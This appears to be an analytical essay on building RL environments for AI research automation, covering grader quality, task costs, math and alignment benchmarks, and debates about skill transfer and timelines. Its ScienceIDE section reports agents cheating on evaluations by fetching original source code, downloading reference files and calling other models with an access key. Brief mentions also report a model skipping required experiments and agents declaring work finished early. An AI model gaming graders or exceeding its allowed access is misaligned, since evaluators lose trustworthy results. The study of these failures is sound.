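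Some AI companies now do several of these things. Xiaomi's report on its latest models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes execution checks, audits of rollouts and adversarial tests of the graders, both before and during training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek re-audits tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run, because new attempts can expose faults that earlier ones did not. A task that has passed its checks may therefore need checking again when a stronger model trains on it.

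### A billion dollars' worth of tasks

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many environments an AI company could afford. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year could spend $1 billion of that on environments. That would buy 10 million at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He thinks it could be reasonable to spend roughly as much on building an environment as on training in it. For a hard coding task, he estimates that training costs $10–$1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10–$1 each.

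Greenblatt was writing about software engineering. If every rollout also has to run an experiment, the rollouts can cost far more than the environment. The table shows how many tasks a billion dollars would cover, counting both the rollouts and $1,000 to build each task. The second row uses the 25-minute, eight-GPU runs from the study that trained an ideator, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The laboratory prices are illustrative.

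| Type of rollout | Cost of one rollout | Tasks, at 100 rollouts each | Tasks, at 1,000 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding attempt | $1 | 909,000 | 500,000 |
| Machine-learning experiment | $10 | 500,000 | 91,000 |
| Cheap laboratory test | $100 | 91,000 | 9,900 |
| Expensive laboratory test | $1,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |

The budget still covers plenty of machine-learning tasks, but far fewer laboratory tasks. Nearly all the money in the last two rows goes on experiments, so cheaper environments would hardly help. A company can reuse a software environment in later training runs, as Greenblatt points out. It could reuse a laboratory task too, but a new model would propose new experiments that the laboratory would have to run.

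Faults also waste more money when rollouts are expensive. At $100 a rollout, a task with a broken grader wastes $10,000 over 100 rollouts, which would justify paying specialists to spend several days checking it. But if the only way to check the grader is to repeat the experiment, checking has the same laboratory costs and delays as training.

### Tasks for five cents

In 2025, Greenblatt doubted that AI could soon build high-quality environments mostly by itself, and guessed that this might take about three years. AI can already produce tasks for a tiny fraction of what people charge. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports making 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, and *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) reports producing 37,484 tasks at about five cents each. At that price, a million tasks would cost $50,000 instead of a billion dollars.

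The recursive method starts from a working task, adds steps to its solution, and updates the tests and instructions to match. It keeps the new task only if the solution passes the tests in a fresh copy of the environment and the agent can find every requirement in the instructions or files. Then it repeats the process on the new task. After 15 rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chance of solving a task at least once in four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. RL on these tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks by 12% to 41% relative to their original values.

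But a task can pass its own tests and still be bad. *T1* (2026) also built tasks recursively, then had a language model audit 15,000 that had passed an automatic check. The auditor accepted 5,902, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. Reasons for rejection included hidden requirements and weak tests, the faults OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tasks. *T1* repaired 6,875 tasks by rewriting only the instructions, then audited them again.

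AI-built websites have similar problems. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks on the sites as first generated, and 90.7% after three rounds of automatic repair. Training on the unrepaired sites worked poorly because many attempts failed due to faults in the sites. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates about 35,000 candidate tasks a day for ordinary and scientific software. With all its checks in place, 94.5% of its graders ran without crashing, though a grader that runs can still give the wrong score. Without the language model that reviews the graders, only about 62% ran.

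Some generated tasks are also easier than they look. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model writes a task in one pass, models of similar ability can often solve it despite its convoluted wording. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measures depth, which is roughly the number of successive turns a task requires. In 34 of 35 comparisons, the original task from an environment had a depth of 10 or less, while a new task built in the same environment had a depth of at least 20. These deeper tasks cost about $1.08 each, which is more than five cents but still very cheap.

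Li and colleagues consider methods for checking that an environment works correctly well established, but say researchers know much less about measuring its diversity, complexity and realism. T1's audit suggests that correctness isn't fully solved either. But repairing faulty environments clearly helps, and auditing with a language model is cheap enough to apply to every task. For tasks on a computer, the shortage of reliable environments looks likely to shrink.

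### Turning scientific software into tasks

Scientific software is a good test of whether this approach can work for science, because experts have already built their knowledge of a field into it. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, made 2,812 tasks from 27 scientific programs, such as an ocean model called MITgcm. People and AI agents shared the work as follows:

1. An agent installs the program, runs its official tests and proposes how to divide it into modules, each with one scientific job.
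2. A domain expert reviews the division. The expert and a curator then decide which outputs matter and how closely they must match those of the original program.
3. An agent works out where to plant bugs or delete routines, and software turns its rules into many candidate tasks.
4. The system accepts a repair task only if the original code passes the checks and the damaged code fails at least one.

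Most of the scientific judgement goes into the second step. A computed value *c* matches the reference value *r* if

$$|c-r|\le a+\rho|r|$$

where *a* is the absolute error allowed and ρ the relative error. If the limits are too tight, the grader rejects correct code because of rounding differences. If they are too loose, it misses real bugs. The team therefore runs each program again with slightly altered starting conditions to see how much the outputs change. In a turbulent flow, tiny differences grow quickly and no limit on individual values works, so the grader compares averages or conserved quantities instead.

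The model also gets partial credit. If the damaged code scores *f* and the model's version scores *r* (here a score, not a reference value), the reward is (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f*), or 0 if that is negative. With *f* = 0.6, a version that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.75. If the reward were the raw score, the model could get 0.6 by changing nothing.

Simulated experiments don't strain Greenblatt's budget the way laboratory experiments do. Geng and colleagues estimate that 3,195 graded attempts cost $703, or about $0.22 each, excluding the cost of building the tasks.

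They then used two of the programs to train a 4-billion-parameter model with RL. After 30 updates, its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for a plasma simulator and from 0.286 to 0.571 for ocean chemistry. There were only 14 and 21 test tasks, respectively. These tasks came from the same programs as the training tasks, and the instructions named the faulty line. As with Lorup's replication worlds, the skill may not carry over to other software.

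One training run also went wrong even though the grader was working. Attempts that ran out of turns or tokens usually scored 0, so the model learned to write less per turn. It then ran out of turns before finishing and scored more zeros. The average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57, then fell to 0.08. Geng and colleagues fixed this by not updating the model on attempts that had been cut off, while still counting those attempts' scores in the group average. Without that change, a trainer might have concluded that the tasks were too hard.

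### How well quality held up

Geng and colleagues audited their tests of existing models and found several leaks. The task files specified that agents had no internet access, but 19 setup scripts had switched it back on. In 5,314 attempts, agents issued 455 commands aimed at the original source code. At least 21 of these retrieved it, and the grader marked 13 of those attempts as solved.

Closing off the agents' containers would not have prevented all the cheating. Gemini could use its provider's web tool, and in one attempt it downloaded an exact copy of an original file. DeepSeek V4 Pro used its access key to call other models on 20 tasks and solved 13 of them. Correcting for this lowered its score from 0.365 to 0.294.

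These leaks affected a small share of attempts, and the researchers found and closed them. But Geng and colleagues say that they have not yet tested their graders against deliberate reward hacking, and that no outside group has audited the graders.

It's also unclear whether the graders are right to fail some of the strong models' solutions. On 85 hard tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 did best with 67.1%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63.1%. A model-assisted review attributed about 71% of Fable's failures and 65% of Astra's to not matching the program's conventions. In one task, both models wrote code that ran but left out a rule for when to keep the previous time step. The code doesn't spell out some of these conventions. Inferring them may be a real skill, since a program can give wrong results if one routine breaks a convention that the others rely on. But a test that requires an unstated convention can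 also resemble the SWE-bench test that required an unstated function name. Geng and colleagues don't take the failures as evidence that the graders are wrong, though they acknowledge that a legitimate alternative may disagree with the reference. Someone who knows the program well would have to judge each case.

The need for such people limits how far the approach can grow. The 2,812 tasks come from 64 approved environments, or about 44 tasks each. At that rate, a million tasks would require about 23,000 environments. Even if expert review cost $10,000 for each, the total would be $230 million, well within Greenblatt's billion. Finding 23,000 suitable modules and enough people who understand them would be harder. Geng and colleagues, who are aiming for 1,000 environments, also warn that tasks made from one module can share the same code and assumptions. A million tasks would therefore cover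 much less science than a million unrelated tasks would.

All of this also requires a working program to compare with. ScienceIDE's scheme includes a category for discovery tasks, but in every task made so far, the model has to repair, rewrite or speed up existing code. Geng and colleagues say that open-ended research would need checks that allow for competing hypotheses and for results that aren't in any reference.

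## Do models trained on checkable tasks do well at research that is hard to check?

A company that can't grade open-ended research may still be able to train models to do it by having them practise on coding, mathematics and other work that a program can score, just as students solve exercises with known answers before they do research of their own. If the skill transfers well, the difficulty of building discovery environments will hardly delay research automation. If it transfers poorly, AI will stay weak at research until developers overcome the obstacles described so far or find another way to train it.

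Training studies on smaller models have had mixed results. Lorup's model barely improved outside the procedure it had practised, while Faraday did well on papers from sciences it hadn't trained on. Only a few companies could run such a study on the strongest models, so outsiders have to compare how finished models perform on easy-to-check and hard-to-check research.

### Open problems with a proof checker

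Mathematics offers the clearest checks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones for their difficulty and importance. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and can run Lean as it works.

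OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, in 15 and 16 hours. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 |
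| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 |
| Others | None | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt but never solved most of them. But the requirement to use Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier, its written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. The Lean version was that long mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the written proof could cite.

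The results are also already out of date. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release on 6 October. That release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem are still too hard for it.

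Mathematicians have verified only part of the release. In late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, the release is strong evidence that a model can solve open problems when a person or a program can check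 the answer.

Most of the complaints concern things that Lean doesn't check, such as the writing and whether the written and formal proofs agree. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The team found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper, though Hansen thinks it probably solves the problem.

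A formal proof can also establish less than its publisher claims, so even after Lean confirms that a proof is valid, people still have to judge whether it proves what they wanted. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, and described the result as part of another famous prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement explicitly excludes the weak form of existence OpenAI proved, unless the solver also establishes further properties.

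These weaknesses may partly reflect a lack of effort, since OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers. The model might also have done more of the hard-to-check work than OpenAI has disclosed. Infobae reports that some mathematicians think the model posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

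### Alignment research with a score to raise

Some AI research is also easy to check. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, from an Anthropic fellowship programme) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

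The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.9, the share is 0.8. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method with shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents couldn't score well if they neglected any benchmark. The system also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities and never showed the agents the test questions.

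The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too. Using several benchmarks was important, because methods that improved results on only one did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each and collected 30 ideas from them, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. The comparison is therefore better evidence that it helps to test many methods than that the agents had better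 ideas.

People had already made the problem measurable by choosing the behaviours and validating the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems like this, and contrast them with alignment research that is hard to supervise, such as finding information that is stored in a model but missing from its answers.

### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on open research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and those researchers, who had worked on the questions for months, could judge its work in detail.

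The first question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from what it expects (the paper calls this project TabPFN, after one such model). For each, the agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude, GPUs for experiments and the open web, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. One author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

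| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

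The agents went wrong when they decided what to do with those hypotheses. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches with small or artificial datasets and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no method of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed tests. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

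The agents also got plenty of criticism from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts as a conference referee would and did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have used a benchmark score to check whether a change had helped, but with the reviews they had to work out which objections were serious and what to try instead.

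Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reviews like these could provide a reward for RL, because the reviewer recognised bad papers that the agent could not improve. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer might reject everything, which would make its verdicts useless as a reward. The reviewer was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the experts knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. A skilled person given six days might also have written a paper that a conference would reject, but nobody ran that comparison. More time might not have helped the agents, however, because both left more than half of their Claude budget unspent and the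 experts objected mainly to the agents' choice of data and experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool to check whether the software or the model was to blame. GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and leaving little to scale up the best one. It used more realistic data than Claude had, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contained no new contribution. The team plans a larger study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The newer models matter because neither model in the first study is now among the strongest.

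AI-written papers have occasionally passed peer review. One of three papers from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and a main conference accepted a paper that another system, Zochi, produced with human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give these results little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference reviews are also unreliable. In experiments at NeurIPS, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

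The alignment agents and the paper-writing agents ran on the same model, so a difference in the model can't explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. But we can't attribute the whole difference to the presence of a score, because the tasks differed in other ways too. The alignment agents had to beat 30 untested ideas, while the paper-writing agents had to impress experts who had spent months on the question.

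### Checking in training and checking at work

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt suggests that it matters who can do the checking, and when. He ranks tasks as follows, from those that AI does best to those it does worst (the examples are illustrative):

1. The model can check its own work as it goes. If it is copying an existing program, for example, it can compare the two programs' outputs.
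2. A trainer can grade the result, but the model can't easily check it. This is the case in a simulated world with a hidden law.
3. The result is hard for anyone to check, as with the two research papers.

He estimates that performance drops most when the model can no longer check its own work, with a much smaller further drop when the trainer can't grade it either.

When a task is easy to check, developers can use the check as a reward in training or to compare versions of a model. The finished model can also write tests, find its mistakes and fix them as it works. Greenblatt says he had not properly accounted for easy checking helping in both ways.

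To see how much self-checking can help, suppose a project has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It retries a step whenever it notices a mistake, and it never rejects correct work.

| Share of mistakes the model notices | Chance that every step ends up right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model's skill at individual steps is the same in every row. A model that can check its work may therefore complete far longer projects without being a better programmer or researcher, and its success on them is weak evidence of how well it would do without the checks.

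Greenblatt estimates that the time horizon of the best public models was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he estimates that the time horizon was a half or a third of METR's figure. These estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold gap between the easiest software tasks and ordinary company work, but they are one person's rough estimates. The gap for open-ended research could be larger, because much ordinary company work is fairly easy to check.

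If Greenblatt is right that a model's ability to check its own work matters most, better graders in training would help less than their designers hope, because the model would have no grader to reveal the answer when it works on a real open question. Discovery environments could partly make up for this by rewarding models for checking themselves, for instance by repeating a measurement or testing the purity of a sample. But he offers no measurements of how well models do on tasks that only the trainer can check. If developers have trained models less on such tasks, that could also explain why models do badly on them.

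### What Greenblatt's trials found

Greenblatt based his views partly on projects he gave to AI agents in early 2026, using software he wrote to coordinate them. He judged the results himself and describes only the general type of each task.

| Project | What the agents achieved, in human working time |
|---|---|
| Two very large software projects, cheap to check | About 3–12 months of useful work |
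| Improving something already well optimised in AI research, also cheap to check | A few days to just over a week |
| Small AI safety projects, fairly straightforward | Portions worth a day to a few weeks |

The software projects would have taken people 3–30 years of work in total, so the agents didn't finish them. One result came close to a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The agents sometimes chose the wrong priorities or declared themselves finished too early, but these mistakes did little lasting damage because the agents could keep testing and improving the program.

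The AI research task was also easy to check, yet the agents made much less progress because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. In the safety projects, the main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement about what was worth doing and whether a result was good. Greenblatt often compensated by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would, including on things of little value.

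### Easy to check or easy to split up?

Tasks that are easy to check are often also easy to divide into small pieces, which might explain the models' success just as well. Much large software consists of separate features that an agent can add one at a time. Greenblatt notes that programs with many interacting processes or difficult algorithms are harder to build this way. He considers it an open question how often someone has to understand the whole system before improving part of it.

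Separating the two explanations would require tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, and tasks that are easy to divide but hard to check. The evidence so far includes rough examples of both.

| | Easier to divide | Harder to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to check | Large software projects: months of useful work | Erdős problems: 2 of 68 in the official run |
| Harder to check | Literature reviews: impressed both experts | Open research questions: both papers rejected |

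This is weaker evidence than it first seems that dividing the work matters more. Mathematicians had failed for years to solve the Erdős problems, and few people could solve even one of them in 72 hours, so solving two is a far more exceptional result than writing two papers that a conference would reject. The literature reviews weren't uniformly good either. The final papers cited 36 and 16 works, compared with 69 and 52 in the originals, and Kirgis and colleagues say the papers engaged with the literature only superficially.

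The two explanations have different consequences for training. If models mainly need checks, research will stay hard for them wherever nobody can supply a check. If they mainly need small pieces, a person or another model could divide up a research project for them, and the existing training on short tasks would help more with research. Somebody would still have to work out which parts the project needed and when to abandon it, and the agents in both unpublished papers failed at this kind of judgment.

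### Would training on discovery transfer better?

Training on research might also improve models at other tasks. The blogger shash42 (Shashwat Goel) argues that training on scientific discovery would teach models abilities they lack in every domain, because research requires long-term planning, adapting to new findings, reasoning about uncertainty, learning from few examples and exploring out of curiosity. He compares this with training language models on internet text, which taught them many skills that nobody had trained separately. Training on research would go beyond the existing knowledge in that text by teaching models how to find out more.

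The failures in the unpublished papers fit his list well. The agents stuck to failing plans, drew strong conclusions from small experiments and gave up exploring too soon. A model that had learned by doing research might avoid these mistakes, and the same skills would be useful in business or engineering.

However, a task that requires an ability doesn't necessarily teach it. For example, Lorup's model learned to skip experiments it was supposed to run. shash42 also admits he has little idea what the training would look like. He says that it is unclear how to turn the scientific literature into environments, that much of science needs laboratories or human subjects, and that even research done on computers would require many times more computing power than companies had built when he wrote.

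Greenblatt is more doubtful about transfer in general. He suspects that good judgement comes mainly from pre-training on text or from RL in the same field, and carries over poorly between fields. He estimates that pre-training improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, so judgement would lag in any field that RL hasn't covered. If he is right, discovery environments for chemistry would improve a model's judgement in chemistry but do little for it in economics, and companies couldn't rely on training in coding and mathematics to make models good researchers.

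### What nobody outside the companies can see

AI companies don't publish the tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell from a model's performance why it does well. If a new model wrote an excellent paper on an open question, its skill might have transferred from coding and mathematics, or the company might have trained it on thousands of research projects graded by experts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI did not even publish the prompts behind its mathematical results.

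Failures are easier to interpret. If Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 only on tasks that a program can check, the rejected papers suggest that too little skill carried over. If the company also trained it on research, even that training was not enough. Either way, the model's ability on checkable tasks did not make it a good independent researcher on these two questions. But the papers can't show how much better it would have been with discovery environments.

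Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 points on a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, but scored 164 on the software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both subjects have good automatic checks. If training on one improved the other equally, the same model should lead in both. The differences are small, but they suggest that skill is somewhat specialised even among checkable subjects, perhaps because OpenAI and Anthropic trained on different mixtures of tasks.

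Repeating the test with unpublished papers on each new generation of models would reveal more than running it once. If models kept improving at coding and mathematics while experts kept rejecting their papers for the same reasons, that would be good evidence of weak transfer. If the papers improved too, outsiders would still need to know what the companies had trained the models on before concluding that discovery environments were unnecessary.

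## What are the arguments that these difficulties delay research automation, and do they hold?

Poor transfer would make discovery environments valuable, but it wouldn't by itself mean that forecasts of research automation are too early. Forecasters may already have allowed for the difficulty of building these environments, and AI might automate much of research without them. The main arguments for a delay rest on different assumptions, so rebutting one may not rebut the others.

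### The hard paths hypothesis

The oldest of these arguments dates from a time when language models could do little reasoning. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, asks what it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His "hard paths" hypothesis is that few environments would do it. The argument runs:

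1. A neural network learns what its environment rewards, and training improves it in small steps.
2. In most environments, the easiest steps lead to narrow skills, even if a general intelligence would eventually score higher.
3. Designers don't know which features of an environment would lead to general intelligence instead.
4. So AGI will probably take longer than progress in computing and algorithms suggests.

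Ngo's main evidence for the second premise is that researchers once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but ended up with programs that could only play those games. He gives little weight to the fact that humans became generally intelligent without a designer, because anyone who asks the question must live in a world where that happened, however rare such worlds are. He expects that if every animal species had as many neurons as we do, without needing extra weight or energy, and evolved for another hundred million years, most would still not discover scientific laws. He also suggests that AI might need thousands or millions of example theories before it could learn to produce new ones, and there have been far fewer theories as important as Newton's.

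A commenter replied that environments weren't what limited AI. A lack of simulators hadn't held back progress on Go, some Atari games remained unsolved, and OpenAI had trained its new language model, GPT-3, on less than one full pass through its training text. Ngo conceded that environments were probably not the main obstacle at the time, but said he was thinking of the coming decades. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times more computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on.

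Evidence from language models has since supported both sides. Learning to predict text gave them broad abilities that nobody had designed an environment to teach, which counts against Ngo's second premise. But AI companies now buy environments in large numbers, which suggests that the existing ones are not enough.

Ngo and his critics would now disagree mainly about how much a model learns from an environment beyond the skill it practises there. A company could find out by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, then testing them all on kinds that none had trained on. If the copies with more varied training did much better on the new kinds, general ability would be fairly easy to reach, but if each copy improved only at what it had practised, Ngo would be right. Training studies on smaller models have so far had mixed results. Even if Ngo is right about AGI,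 AI could automate a good deal of research without being that general.

### Models that need separate lessons

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, bases a different argument on how companies train models now. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Much recent progress has come from data aimed at the skills that companies measure, including examples written by paid experts and custom environments.
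2. A system with a general ability to learn wouldn't need so much preparation.
3. So current models lack what he calls the "critical core of learning", and covering every skill by hand will be slow and extremely expensive.

Millidge compares this to expert systems, an older kind of AI for which specialists wrote down their reasoning as rules. He says the argument has moved him only slightly towards longer timelines and that he has no detailed evidence. He proposes testing the importance of data by training old and new model designs on old and new data.

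*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, did nearly that with small models. It combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared how much computing each combination needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Changing both gave a yearly gain that compounds to a factor of about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so the gains may overlap, or the estimates may be inaccurate.

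This supports Millidge's claim that data matters a great deal, but the better data was mostly web text filtered more carefully. The experiment included no RL environments, and large models may benefit less from careful filtering. The experiment also can't test the second premise, on which the argument about timelines depends.

Patel argues more sharply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless to build in so many skills beforehand, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't close. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a separate training process for the way her laboratory prepares slides and for every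 other small task, whereas a human assistant can learn them all without special training software.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* suggests the opposite. Companies might automate most jobs by repeatedly identifying a valuable skill that models lack, building environments for it and including them in the next training run, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. The commenter adds that models already generalise somewhat, for example by improving at Pokémon without training on it, and that AI is taking over parts of the process. Faster AI research might also produce a better method of learning.

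Patel finds the last possibility implausible because he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also argues that companies wouldn't teach models to make presentation slides if they expected to automate AI research soon. That inference is weak, because customers will pay for slides now. He also presents only two outcomes, leaving out a likely third in which models gradually get better at learning on the job while built-in skills remain useful. Patel himself expects gradual progress of this kind.

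The macrophage example suggests a test. Researchers could have each new model make the routine judgements of an unfamiliar laboratory, and count how many corrections it needs before it is as reliable as a new technician. If the count kept falling from one model to the next in fields for which companies had built no environments, the commenter's hopes would look justified, but if it stayed high, that would be good evidence for Millidge and Patel's view that hand-built training doesn't produce a general ability to learn.

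### Practice that only the outside world can provide

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies can't build the most important practice at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. His argument is:

1. Models become good at what they practise.
2. For most work, the available text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Training on it is like learning chess from commentary instead of games.
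3. Simulations can't fill the gap, because nobody knows how customers, voters or opponents will behave until they do.
4. So an AI that improves itself inside a data centre will raise its scores on its own tests without becoming superintelligent in most other fields. For that, companies will have to deploy it widely and learn from the results.

Reed makes an exception for coding, where the text is the work itself. He also doesn't deny that AI could automate AI research. His argument therefore implies a delay in what comes after that, including the automation of other sciences.

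Reed argues that automatic scores mislead because software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found a similar problem on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents often wrote code that worked but needed changes to its tests, formatting or general quality before anyone could use it. However, a trainer can also reward good formatting and thorough tests. The evidence shows that common graders are incomplete, which is a weaker claim than Reed's.

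Reed's third premise is also more convincing for business than for science. He takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that the information in a market doesn't exist until people make their choices. The hardness of an alloy doesn't depend on anyone's choices, and a company can measure it in its own laboratory without selling anything. For this kind of science, Reed's argument reduces to the claim that experiments are slow and expensive. The argument is stronger for questions such as which findings other scientists will be able to use.

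A commenter on Reed's essay raises the possibility of "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise after long training. If this happened across fields, data from a few industries where AI is easy to deploy might be enough. But nobody knows how much data that would take, so the possibility of grokking gives little reason to expect that a few industries will suffice.

Companies could test Reed's claim by comparing each model's progress on their own science tests with its progress in outside laboratories that have shared no data with them. If he is right, scores on the companies' tests will improve much faster than results in those laboratories.

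### Too little feedback on taste

AI researchers often argue for longer timelines from research taste:

1. People develop taste by seeing which ideas turn out well.
2. This takes years, and even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be.
3. Language-model judges, human preferences and simulated research can't replace that feedback.
4. So RL will improve taste only slowly, and research automation will have to wait.

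Patel's examples of theories that were slow to be confirmed, such as heliocentrism, support the second premise. Greenblatt's experience gives some support to the conclusion. In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, he says that models' taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

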